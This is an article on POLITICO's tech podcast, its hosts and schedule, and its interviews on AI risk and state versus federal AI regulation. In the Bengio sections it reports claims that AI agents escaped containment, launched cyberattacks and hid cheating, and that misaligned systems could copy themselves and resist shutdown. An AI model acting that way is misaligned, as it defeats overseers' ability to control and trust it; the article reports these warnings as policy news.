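# The POLITICO Tech podcast and its interviews on AI policy and AI risk

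## What the podcast was and how it changed

POLITICO Tech was a podcast about technology and politics from POLITICO, a news organisation in the Washington area. The reporter Steven Overly hosted it from August 2023 to December 2025, first every weekday, then twice a week, then weekly. In interviews of about twenty minutes, he asked legislators, officials, company executives, researchers and campaigners how new technology was affecting government and how government planned to respond. Artificial intelligence became the main subject of the interviews. In autumn 2026 the feed returned as POLITICO's Decoded podcast, with the technology reporter Calder McHugh as a co-host.

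Existential risk and preemption come up often in the debates that the podcast followed. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state law. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for preemption on the show in February 2025. According to POLITICO's summary of the episode, the firm wanted the federal government rather than the states to regulate how companies develop AI.

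POLITICO began in 2007 and writes largely for people who work in or around government, including legislators and their staff, officials, lobbyists and other journalists. Its subscription service, POLITICO Pro, sells them detailed coverage of individual policy fields. The podcast was free to everyone, but it still sometimes relied on listeners' knowledge of government. For example, a February 2025 episode title mentioned "the tech agenda to watch from Lutnick and co.", a phrase for listeners who already knew Howard Lutnick as the incoming commerce secretary.

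When Overly was named host, Roush (2023) reported in *Overly to host "Politico Tech" podcast* that Overly had covered global trade since early 2021 and, before that, the technology industry's attempts to influence Washington. Overly had earlier covered technology, biotechnology and venture capital at The Washington Post, including the rise and fall of the local company LivingSocial. Project Liberty's *Steven Overly* (2024), a speaker biography for a conference on the future of the internet, says Overly spent seven years at the Post and has a master's degree from Columbia University, where Overly held a fellowship in economics and business journalism. This background in business and lobbying coverage fits the show's subjects. Even an interview with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt about AI and Hollywood covered what Gordon-Levitt wanted from policymakers.

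### From a general news show to POLITICO Tech

The feed is more than three years older than Overly's show. It began on 3 March 2020 with POLITICO Dispatch, a short general news programme. Jeremy Siegel was one of the hosts. A typical edition from 2021 covered the coming climate conference, a fight over vaccine mandates in Florida, and white-collar crime, according to POLITICO's summary. By July 2022, Dispatch episodes ran 10 to 14 minutes and usually had one POLITICO reporter explaining one story. The last one in POLITICO's episode list (2023) was about an abortion case in Indiana and appeared on 15 July 2022.

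No episodes appeared for nearly five months. On 5 December 2022 POLITICO renamed the feed with an episode called "The darkest parts of the internet: Introducing POLITICO Tech". A limited series followed, with nine episodes in two weeks about criminal marketplaces on the darknet and the investigators who pursue them. The feed was then inactive until 1 August 2023, when a two-minute trailer introduced POLITICO Tech again, now as a daily programme. Roush called it a new podcast that day, and in substance it was, although the name was eight months old and the feed already held years of unrelated news.

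The total of more than a thousand episodes in podcast directories covers Dispatch, the darknet series, Overly's show and now Decoded, so it doesn't measure how much POLITICO Tech produced.

The first regular episode, on 2 August 2023, was an interview with Ronnie Chatterji, a departing White House official who had worked on microchips. The next day the Republican senator Todd Young argued against a sweeping AI law, and the day after that the filmmaker Justine Bateman predicted that AI would destroy the film industry. POLITICO described the programme as a "daily download on the disruption that technology is bringing to politics and policy", and early episodes also covered Canada's quarrel with Meta over payments for news, corporate diversity programmes, and the "embassies" that foreign governments had opened in Silicon Valley. AI comes up in the summaries of five of the first twelve episodes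 and ten of the last eleven, which ran from October to December 2025. Those ten still covered a wide range of political subjects, including city government, electricity bills and the federal civil service.

POLITICO published the show on weekdays until 7 March 2025, then on Mondays and Thursdays from 10 March to 17 April. After a week without an episode, the show resumed on 1 May and from then on appeared only on Thursdays, with an occasional week off. POLITICO gave no reason for either cut in the episode summaries from those weeks. The credits it began to print in May 2025 describe a host who "covers the intersection of trade and technology", which suggests that Overly was still reporting on trade as well as presenting.

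Overly's last episode came out on 18 December 2025. The guest, Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, discussed a new program to recruit a thousand technologists into government. The episode's summary contains no farewell or mention of a break.

### How an episode worked

In most episodes, Overly summarized the news in a few sentences and then interviewed one guest. Episodes became far less frequent and slightly longer when the show moved from a weekday to a Thursday schedule. The median length was 18 minutes in the last six weeks of the weekday schedule and 23 minutes in the last eleven weeks of the Thursday schedule. Outliers included the shortest episodes of 2025, at 10 or 11 minutes, and the longest of that autumn, a 41-minute interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

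Nirmal Mulaikal, the producer, sat in as host in January 2025 for a discussion of power plants and data centres, and Phelim Kine, POLITICO's China correspondent, hosted one about Apple that July. Overly recorded some interviews before an audience, including one with Congressman Jay Obernolte in September 2024. POLITICO once reran an episode on a Thursday in November.

Episodes differed mainly in whom the host interviewed: a journalist, usually a POLITICO colleague, or an outside guest, often with a direct interest in the subject. Two episodes from early 2025 about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation led by Elon Musk, illustrate the difference. On 21 February, the POLITICO reporter Adam Wren described an attempt to find out whether government data held by DOGE could end up in Musk's businesses. On 3 March, Anne Marshall, who had recently resigned as a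 director at the US Digital Service over DOGE's staff cuts, explained that decision.

Marshall could tell listeners what the cuts looked like from inside one office, and why one senior person left. Nobody else could have given that account, but Marshall had already taken a side. Wren had no such experience, but a reporter can compare several people's accounts and tell listeners which parts hold up. The drawback is that listeners hear those people's positions second-hand, and the host is questioning a colleague, who has less reason than an official to be evasive but is also challenged less. An outside interview is better evidence of what a senator or a company thinks about AI, while a reporter is probably the better guide to whether the senator's bill will pass.

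The balance between outside guests and journalists shifted with the schedule. Of the 29 weekday episodes between 24 January and 7 March 2025, 17 had an outside guest and 12 had a reporter or a regular POLITICO contributor. Of the 30 new episodes on the Thursday schedule, 24 had an outside guest and 6 relied on journalists. This is probably because a daily programme has little time to book guests, and a colleague who has just written about the day's news is easy to get, whereas a weekly programme can wait for a governor or a chief executive. In its last months, POLITICO Tech was much more of an interview show than it had been in the winter, and it carried less of POLITICO's own reporting.

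### The return as Decoded

On 16 September 2026 POLITICO announced Decoded, a brand for its technology policy coverage worldwide. Roush (2026) reports in *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* that the brand draws on the work of nearly 50 journalists in Washington, Sacramento, London, Brussels and other capitals. The plan included a daily newsletter from 5 October and a series of conferences, the first on the day of the announcement. Jonathan Greenberger, POLITICO's global editor-in-chief, called the subject "the most consequential story of our lifetimes". POLITICO (2026) later scheduled a Decoded summit in San Francisco for 1 December, and on the same day Roush (2026), in *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter*, reported the addition to the brand of Code & Counsel, which follows court cases and enforcement actions against technology companies.

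The Decoded podcast had a less conspicuous start than the newsletter but probably began around the same time, in the last days of September or the first days of October. Roush's September report does not mention a podcast, but by mid-October the old POLITICO Tech feed carried a new description, in which POLITICO promised to explore the "people, policy battles and market forces" behind technology. The directory Pod Engine counted 1,053 episodes in the feed around 19 October, and another directory had counted 1,037 after Overly's final episode in December. If the two count in the same way, POLITICO added only about 16 episodes in ten months. The three most recent came out on Thursday 15, Friday 16 and Monday 19 October, which suggests a weekday schedule. On that schedule, 16 episodes would go back to 28 September. This estimate is rough because directories differ in how they treat trailers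 and deleted episodes.

Pod Engine still lists the show as weekly and hosted by Overly, which fits 2025 better than the present. The New York station WNYC introduces McHugh as co-host of the Decoded podcast in its notes to *How Big Tech Lost the Midterms*, a radio segment about the November 2026 elections. McHugh had been Overly's guest in February 2025, when they discussed the podcaster Joe Rogan's defence of Musk. Brendan Bordelon, who writes the Decoded newsletter with three others, had appeared with Overly in the fourth daily episode and in the show's second-to-last episode. The newsroom behind the two programmes therefore has some continuity. However, Overly is not among the editors and authors Roush names, and the feed's new description doesn't mention the earlier show or the months-long gap between the two.

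An episode of 19 October, "The tech industry is GOP-coded" (GOP means the Republican Party), illustrates the new approach. It was about which political parties Americans associate with the heads of AI companies. In a published excerpt, a speaker describes the political donations of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei has given to Democrats or to groups mostly aligned with them. Altman has given to both sides, though the largest sums, some years ago, went to the Democratic side. Many Americans do not know who these executives are. Those who do are more likely to think they are Republicans, and tend to think Altman and Amodei have similar politics.

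Overly's programme would typically have invited one of the executives, or one of their critics, and asked what the law should be. Here the topic is how voters see the executives, a question about electoral politics asked two weeks before an election. One excerpt is not enough to establish a pattern, and the two episodes before it, one about Europe's place in AI and one with Microsoft's president Brad Smith, would have fitted POLITICO Tech. But the new description's mention of market forces suggests a programme with wider interests than the effect of technology on Washington.

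### What the public record can support

POLITICO publishes show notes with each episode, a summary of about a paragraph that podcast apps and directories copy. These notes are public for the whole run. Full transcripts are much scarcer. Pod Engine has them for 370 of the 1,053 episodes, about a third, and only paying customers can read the complete texts. The recordings could fill the gap in principle, but the feed contains well over 200 hours of audio that can't be searched for a phrase.

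Show notes are good evidence of who appeared, when, and what they came to discuss, but they vary greatly in how much they reveal about a guest's opinions. In July 2025 POLITICO summarised quite fully the position of Vilas Dhar, who runs a technology philanthropy: regulation alone will not keep people in charge of technology, people also need a voice in how companies create it, and a national digital identification system would be a sensible first step. A month later the guest was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy and had just left the White House. POLITICO listed the topics of that episode as the government's role in regulating AI, the sale of American chips to China and the chance of a market bubble, but did not give Ball's view on any of them.

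The notes on Dhar are enough to report an argument, provided it is clear that the wording is POLITICO's paraphrase, but the notes on Ball are enough to report only which subjects came up. Neither summary shows how hard Overly pressed, what the guest conceded or which questions went unanswered, so neither can establish whether the interview was searching or friendly. POLITICO also writes the notes to attract listeners, so an episode's title may be sharper than the conversation was.

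Transcripts are better evidence, but they have faults too. The short excerpt from the 19 October episode misspells Amodei's name in two different ways. Such errors are typical of automatic transcription and are a reason to check any quotation against the audio. The audio can also change after release. POLITICO altered the 11 December 2025 episode, a conversation with two of its reporters about President Trump's plan to override state AI laws, because the original misdescribed Andreessen Horowitz's policy position. The notes mention the correction but don't include details of the mistake.

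## Interviews about the dangers of AI

POLITICO Tech's guests warned about AI for different reasons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio feared that it could destroy humanity, while the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley feared that one company would abandon its promises to the public. POLITICO's summaries of these interviews usually end with what the guest wanted government to do.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

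Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin appeared in POLITICO Tech's *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'* (2023) on 18 September, seven weeks into the show's run. The episode notes described them as the co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, who had spent years pressing social media companies to change their business models and were now doing the same with AI. They said Washington would have to move faster to keep AI's risks in check.

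POLITICO did not list those risks, but Harris and Raskin had described them earlier that year in a talk called "The AI Dilemma" and in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In the essay, they argued that social media had been humanity's first contact with AI. Companies tuned fairly simple programs to choose posts that would hold people's attention, and society became more polarised. They said companies were now in the same kind of race to release far more capable programs, which can write and speak. They proposed buying time for laws and institutions to catch up. The Center's own podcast, Your Undivided Attention, recommended the essay to listeners as an appeal to world leaders.

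The comparison with social media is a good reason to distrust a hurried commercial release, but a weaker reason to expect human extinction, since social media never threatened that. Harris also warned that AI could pose an existential threat to the entire world, according to the summary of *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024), an interview on the business podcast How I Built This.

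Bengio's first interview, *Why one ‘godfather of AI’ warns humans must exert control* (2024), came out on 8 February 2024. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. POLITICO described a change of heart in a scientist who had devoted most of his career to making AI smarter and now wanted to prevent it from destroying humanity. He was not thrilled to be called its godfather. He also told Overly which policies he was seeking around the world, but POLITICO did not name them in its summary.

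Two months earlier, he had made his case to a US Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios" in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023). He began with the speed of progress, noting that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, from October 2023, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers wrote that this speed worried them because companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own, and nobody knows how to make sure those goals are the intended ones. A system with the wrong goals could win people's trust, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to switch it off. The researchers asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and asked governments to be ready to license the most capable systems.

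POLITICO ran the interview again on 12 June 2024 because Overly was in Canada for a summit and, according to the notes to POLITICO Tech's *REBROADCAST* (2024), the trip got him thinking about another Canadian who had been on the show.

In the same month Overly interviewed Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI had spent most of its history on technical research and had only recently turned to politics. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now the institute's top priority. Its staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) in time. They had become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

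POLITICO presented Bourgon as someone who did not know exactly what existential threats AI poses but thought people should prepare for them anyway. Bourgon has since defended this position with a historical comparison in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). People who had never seen a gun could count the men on a European ship and expect to win, unable to name the weapon that was about to defeat them. The comparison explains why a threat can be real and still hard to specify, but it assumes that AI will be far enough ahead of people for the argument to hold.

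POLITICO also wrote that Bourgon feared what could happen if AI fell into the wrong hands, which is a poor summary of what MIRI believes. "The wrong hands" suggests terrorists or hostile governments. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, a paper for the same Senate forum that Bengio attended, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. On that view, a careful American company could also cause the disaster, and keeping AI away from enemies would not prevent it. Bourgon may have talked about misuse with Overly as well, but someone who read only the summary would come away with a more familiar worry that is easier to fit into existing security policy.

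The "tech restrictions" mentioned in the summary are not specified. A few weeks before the interview, MIRI (2024) sent Senator Mitt Romney's office comments on a proposed framework for extreme AI risks, warning of disaster if developers did not handle smarter-than-human AI with extreme care. By May 2026, Bourgon was calling for an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence until scientists understand far better how to do it safely. He told Clearer Thinking that MIRI's draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to register any linked group of chips equivalent to 16 or more of Nvidia's H100 processors.

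Developers already exceed the upper limit. MIRI set it low because training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable system each year. Bourgon concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but he says policymakers often call the companies' current plans crazy once he explains them.

### From preventing catastrophe to defending safety policy

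Bengio returned on 7 February 2025, a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Both of his interviews lasted about twenty minutes, but POLITICO framed them differently. In 2024, it described him as trying to stop AI from destroying humanity and promoting new policies. In the notes to POLITICO Tech's *An AI safety expert’s plea in Paris* (2025), it wrote that the international agenda had "shifted dramatically" from mitigating the technology's risks to "rolling it out fast", and that Bengio was urging leaders not to give up on safety. This time POLITICO did not name a catastrophe and presented the safety debate itself as being in danger.

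Bengio was still concerned about the risks. In late January he had published the first International AI Safety Report, a review by about a hundred experts that he chaired. Governments had requested it after the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. But governments were now changing course, and the Paris summit matched POLITICO's description. *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (Axios, 2025) reported that speakers consistently put the opportunities far ahead of the threats. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out.

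The change had begun before Donald Trump returned to office. In May 2024 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, came on the show to discuss a "next chapter" of AI policy that would focus on the technology's upsides. Politico noted in its summary that much of Biden's AI agenda until then had been about its dangers.

Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who had spent two years on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also made two appearances that differed in this way. In the episode *Will Hurd on his time at Open AI*, he discussed his warning that AI is too powerful to leave in the hands of a few Silicon Valley players. When he returned on 27 January 2025, he was an executive at a defence technology firm, and Politico said he was there to assess Trump's first week of technology policy. Overly asked both men about what the government was doing at the time, which probably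 explains more of the change in framing than any new editorial view of AI risk.

In 2026 Bengio was hopeful about the technical side of AI safety but alarmed about the politics. In January Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". He is pursuing that research through LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. He still believed that researchers could build AI that stays under human control, but he accused the companies of racing ahead without convincing solutions. He called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and international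 agreements. In November CBS News reported that he was no less alarmed (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

Bengio told the Security Council that he was encouraged by the leaders who had called that week for control of frontier AI. Safety policy was gaining ground again, mostly in the months between Overly's last episode and the launch of Decoded. Regular listeners would therefore have heard a good deal about the retreat from safety policy but little about its revival.

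### Optimists and critics with other priorities

The clearest optimists among the guests were Van Jones, a CNN commentator and founder of the organisation Dream Machine, and Arun Gupta, chief executive of the NobleReach Foundation. Overly interviewed them together before an audience in May 2024. According to Politico, they thought "all the doom and gloom" about AI obscured its larger benefits. They wanted more communities to embrace the technology and more technology workers to enter public service.

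This claim is about the balance between benefits and harms. Someone could accept it and still think that even a small chance of extinction justifies strict precautions, because no benefit would compensate for extinction. It is fair to say that Jones and Gupta thought the fear excessive, but POLITICO's summary contains no estimate of that chance from either man and no reply to the argument that people could lose control of AI. It also doesn't show whether they had considered extinction at all.

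Alondra Nelson objected to Vice President JD Vance, who told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Nelson, who had led the work on Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was in the audience. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the final statement, which 60 other nations had agreed to. Overly called Nelson in Paris for her reaction, and POLITICO Tech published the interview on 13 February as *A skeptical take on Vance's AI agenda* (2025).

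She explained her reasoning in a speech at the Élysée Palace the night before Vance's, with Vance among the guests. In *Three Fallacies*, Nelson (2025) called the choice between safety and progress false. She said environmental standards had driven the development of catalytic converters and aviation rules had produced safer aircraft. She also denied that the market would deliver AI's benefits automatically.

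These examples count against Vance's suggestion that attention to safety is the opposite of success in building. They do not prove that every safety rule pays for itself, and an AI company could reply that its foreign competitors face no equivalent of the American emissions standard. Nelson listed discrimination, damage to security and the disruption of social cohesion as threats, but not extinction. Nelson wanted AI governed at least as much as Bengio did, but because of different harms.

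Meredith Whittaker of Signal also put other harms first. When she appeared on 23 October 2025, Politico introduced her as a Google employee turned vocal critic of the industry and listed the topics as the future of Big Tech, privacy in a world of AI, and Silicon Valley's influence on politics. The episode's title referred to her views on "AI hype and the end of privacy".

Whittaker had explained the privacy problem that March at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. A software agent that books concert tickets and tells the user's friends about the concert needs access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and private messages. The agent will probably send much of that information to a company's servers for processing. Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but an agent on one person's phone could read them too, so the encryption would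 no longer protect anyone in the chat.

Even a mediocre AI agent with broad permissions could pose this danger. Whittaker had also argued in 2023 that warnings about superintelligent machines distract from the power of the corporations that control AI. The word "hype" suggests she doubts some of the industry's claims about what AI can do, and anyone with those doubts has less reason to fear losing control of it. She therefore has something in common with the optimists on existential risk, though she is far more hostile to the companies.

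Overly raised a related suspicion with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who came on the show in 2024 to argue for safety testing and product standards. Clark said that building a safe model would set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Politico's summary of the episode includes the question of whether such rules would "ultimately help established companies like his". The question matters because testing costs a large firm proportionately less than a small one. Clark's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it is a weak argument against it, since a rule that favours Anthropic can still be a good rule.

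### The last eight months

Page Hedley appeared on the podcast on 8 May 2025, the week OpenAI announced that it would no longer try to break away from the nonprofit that controls it. Hedley had campaigned against the breakaway, but Politico said he was not "taking a victory lap". He told Overly that the reversal still left some doubt about the company's commitment to its founding mission of building AI that is good for humanity.

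Hedley wanted a legal remedy. In April he had organised an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, to stop the restructuring. The signatories argued that OpenAI's founders had deliberately placed the mission above investors' profits, and that the nonprofit's control allowed public officials to enforce that promise. Existential risk was part of the reason for the letter. If a company may one day build something that could escape human control, it matters a great deal whether its directors are legally free to put safety before revenue.

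Father Paolo Benanti, a professor and the Vatican's de facto adviser on AI, was the guest on 17 July. Politico opened its summary of the episode with Pope Leo XIV's repeated warnings that AI "poses a danger to humanity" and described the Catholic Church as a vocal sceptic while the United States and other governments were turning away from regulation. Benanti asked regulators to accept a duty to make tough decisions. He had long promoted what he calls "algorethics", the idea that developers should build ethical limits into software from the start.

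The pope probably meant something different from Bengio, although their phrases sound alike. Two months earlier, in his first address to the cardinals, Leo had said that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour", all of which a society could lose without anyone dying or any machine escaping control.

Between 1 May and 18 December 2025, POLITICO released 30 new episodes and one repeat. Of the new episodes, 20 have "AI" or "OpenAI" in the title, and another three mention AI only in their summaries. Of all these summaries, only the one for Benanti's interview describes AI as a danger to humanity. In July, POLITICO wrote of a "power struggle between humanity and technology", but only to introduce Vilas Dhar's case for giving people more say over technology in general.

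Six of the 20 new AI episodes dealt mainly with law and federal strategy, including the state AI moratorium. Three were about government use of AI, and three about investment or the competition between regions to attract it. Two were about energy, and two about copyright and payment for creative work. The other four were the interviews with Hedley, Benanti and Whittaker, and one about unemployment with Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to Biden.

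The warnings of 2023 and 2024 came from only a handful of episodes of a daily programme, so this should not be read as a sudden drop. No summary from the 29 weekday episodes between 24 January and 7 March 2025 describes AI as a danger to humanity either, though Bengio's second interview comes closest. Guests may also have raised the subject in conversations that POLITICO summarised under another heading, as Dean Ball or Whittaker could easily have done.

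The wording of the later summaries still gives some idea of what POLITICO expected listeners to care about. Apart from one guest's job title, the word "risk" appears in three of the 31 summaries. Whittaker discussed privacy risks, and Congressman Suhas Subramanyam discussed the risk that hackers will use quantum computers to steal data. In an October interview, San Jose mayor Matt Mahan talked about California's new AI safety law and "the risk of overregulating technology".

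## Interviews about AI regulation

In May 2024, a group of US senators and the state of Colorado each released a plan for how government should handle AI. POLITICO Tech covered both plans almost immediately, interviewing people who had written them and people who disliked them. A year later, Washington and the states were in open conflict over attempts by Republicans in Congress, and then President Trump, to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Overly returned to that dispute several times before his last episode.

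### The Senate AI roadmap

In her POLITICO Tech interview, Arati Prabhakar discussed the White House's turn to AI's benefits. Politico noted that the remaining dangers could complicate the new tone. Funding was also a difficulty, because Congress had not provided the $81 billion that a 2022 law promised the National Science Foundation over five years. The agency's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, had discussed that money in the previous episode. He was paying for AI research from a shrinking budget and private contributions.

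The Senate AI roadmap was a set of non-binding policy recommendations from the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, and for legislation in areas such as workforce training. On the day of its release, Overly interviewed Reggie Babin, a lobbyist at the law firm Akin who had been Schumer's chief counsel until 2022. Politico expected the roadmap to prompt a flurry of lawmaking, even with an election approaching.

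Young appeared on the podcast later that week to discuss how senators could turn the roadmap into law. He had argued against a sweeping AI law in one of the show's first episodes, and a plan for separate bills on each subject fit that view. Politico called the roadmap about as close to bipartisanship as Washington gets, but wrote that political divisions were already emerging.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer science professor and former White House adviser, was one of dozens of experts the senators had consulted. He told Overly that the result "does feel like a disappointment". He thought it favoured the technology industry and failed to address risks such as bias and deception.

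The omission probably helped the four senators agree. Research grants and training programmes cost taxpayers money but impose no duties on AI companies, whereas a rule against biased systems requires someone to decide what counts as bias and who pays for it. Venkatasubramanian's objection is still serious, because the senators had spent months hearing from experts about problems that the roadmap then did little to address.

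Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) cites a count by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, that Congress had considered 158 bills mentioning AI in two years and passed no comprehensive one. Young had co-authored a plan to spend far more on research, but when he returned to the podcast in June 2025, he was defending the existing federal research budget against Trump's steep cuts.

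### Colorado's AI law

While the senators presented their roadmap, Colorado and Connecticut were trying to become the first states to regulate AI broadly. Mallory Culhane, who wrote POLITICO's Morning Tech newsletter, described the industry's lobbying against both states' bills. Connecticut's governor had threatened a veto, and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, was under pressure to do the same.

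Polis signed the bill. The next week, the podcast's guests included Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Senate majority leader, who had pushed it through. He explained how it had passed and why there was "still a fight ahead".

The law covered what it called high-risk AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists decisions about access to jobs, health care, education and housing. Companies would have to tell consumers when they used such a system. The law also imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use these systems and required a yearly impact assessment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A main purpose was to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, one of the risks that Venkatasubramanian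 found missing from the Senate's plan.

Rodriguez was right about the fight over the law. Polis had expressed "reservations" when he signed it, and in 2025 legislators failed to amend it but moved its starting date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any of it had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists Rodriguez among the sponsors.

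The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It applies to tools that "materially influence" a decision and still requires companies to inform consumers and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law also makes the developer and the company using the tool each pay according to its share of the fault, whereas the 2024 law would have let a person recover the full damages from either one. Under the new law, a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

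Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new law's starting date, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Because the original act never came into force, nobody knows whether its assessments would have prevented discrimination or how much they would have cost. Both sides of the later argument about state laws could therefore cite Colorado with little evidence from the state.

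### The case for and against preemption

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, appeared on the show on 4 February 2025. A week earlier, Overly had devoted an episode to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. POLITICO's *How should states regulate AI?* (2025) presents Andreessen Horowitz's call for preemption in the context of DeepSeek's new model.

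On the day of the interview, Perault published his full case in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), which divides responsibility for AI between Congress and the states. Congress would make any rules on how companies design and build AI models and on how those models perform. States would enforce their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, crime and competition when someone used AI to do harm. He compared AI with the space race, in which Texas and California did not set American policy, and with messaging services, which would work badly if they had to change at every state border.

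Perault's strongest point is that small companies have a harder time complying with many different rules. A large platform may employ hundreds of lawyers and can assign some of them to fifty sets of rules. A start-up may have no full-time lawyer, so it has to take engineers away from the product. Two days after the POLITICO interview, Perault told Marketplace that regulating model development amounts to "a tax on math". He added that no AI company he had talked to wanted permission to break existing law. Stephanie Hughes, who interviewed him for Marketplace, pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz invests in such start-ups and profits when they succeed.

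The line between development and use is harder to draw than Perault suggests. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with decisions about jobs and housing, which are plainly uses, but it also gave duties to developers, because an employer who buys a hiring tool usually can't inspect how it works. Enforcing general laws after the event also does little about the catastrophes Bengio described to Overly three days later, because a developer could lose control of a system while testing it, without any customer misusing it.

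Preemption raises a second problem when Congress has no rule of its own, because it would then replace fifty standards with nothing instead of with one national standard. Perault's essay mentions a pause on state regulation, which a bipartisan House task force had discussed, during which policymakers would gather evidence about the costs and benefits of AI and of regulating it. But the essay also praises states as laboratories for policy. Perault would let them experiment in traditional areas of state law, which would still leave little evidence about rules for AI models.

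A provision in Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 22 May, just after the House of Representatives narrowly passed the bill, Overly discussed the moratorium with Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In its summary, Politico wrote that the industry supported the moratorium, that state attorneys general and "AI safety hawks" fiercely opposed it, and that even some opponents of technology regulation thought it too broad and too long. Politico did not attribute those doubts to Hammond.

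The last of these objections is compatible with most of what Perault says. A ten-year ban is a long commitment in a field where a new model had changed the debate in a weekend, and a broad ban could block state laws unrelated to building models. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute, appeared on the podcast the day after Trump released the AI Action Plan in July. Politico called the plan mostly "a gift to Silicon Valley" because it cut federal regulation and tried to halt state regulation. But another part of the plan would draw technology companies further into Trump's campaign against "wokeness", bringing more political attention to their products.

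Dean Ball, who had helped write the plan, gave his exit interview on 14 August. Two months later Matt Mahan, the Democratic mayor of San Jose, discussed California's new AI safety law, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Mahan wanted his city to adopt AI faster than any other. He and Overly also talked about the risk of too much regulation and Mahan's recent criticism of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had signed the law.

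### Trump's order and the correction

On 11 December, Overly asked the POLITICO reporters Gabby Miller and Brendan Bordelon about Trump's announcement that he would sign an executive order against state AI laws. Politico expected the order to please Silicon Valley executives, anger some Republicans and start a legal battle with states worried about federal overreach. These objections concern the balance of power between the federal government and the states, so a conservative who dislikes AI regulation can share them.

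POLITICO later corrected this episode for "a mischaracterization of Andreessen Horowitz's policy position". Three months before the episode, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) had written in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. They also argued that the Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. Because the firm's position is easy to oversimplify, that paper is a better starting point than any short description, including the corrected one.

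Trump signed the executive order targeting state AI laws. Part of *Trump Signs EO Targeting State AI Laws*, a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers the legal and political challenges the order was likely to face. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* reports that about a week after the signing, Andreessen Horowitz offered Congress its ideas for federal legislation, with child protection and national security at the top. This partly answers the complaint that preemption would leave nothing in place of state rules, though it is only a proposal.

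As of late 2026, California's safety law is in force and Colorado's replacement law is due to start in January, though LawFuel doubts that anyone can say whether the Colorado law would survive a federal challenge. Federal pressure has already had some effect, since Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the state's repeal of its original act to the same worries about overregulation that motivated the Trump administration's efforts.

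### Who was invited

Perault, Hammond, Chilson, Ball and Mahan were the outside guests in these episodes. Most favoured light regulation or federal control. Judging by the summaries, none came on to defend the states' power to write AI laws.

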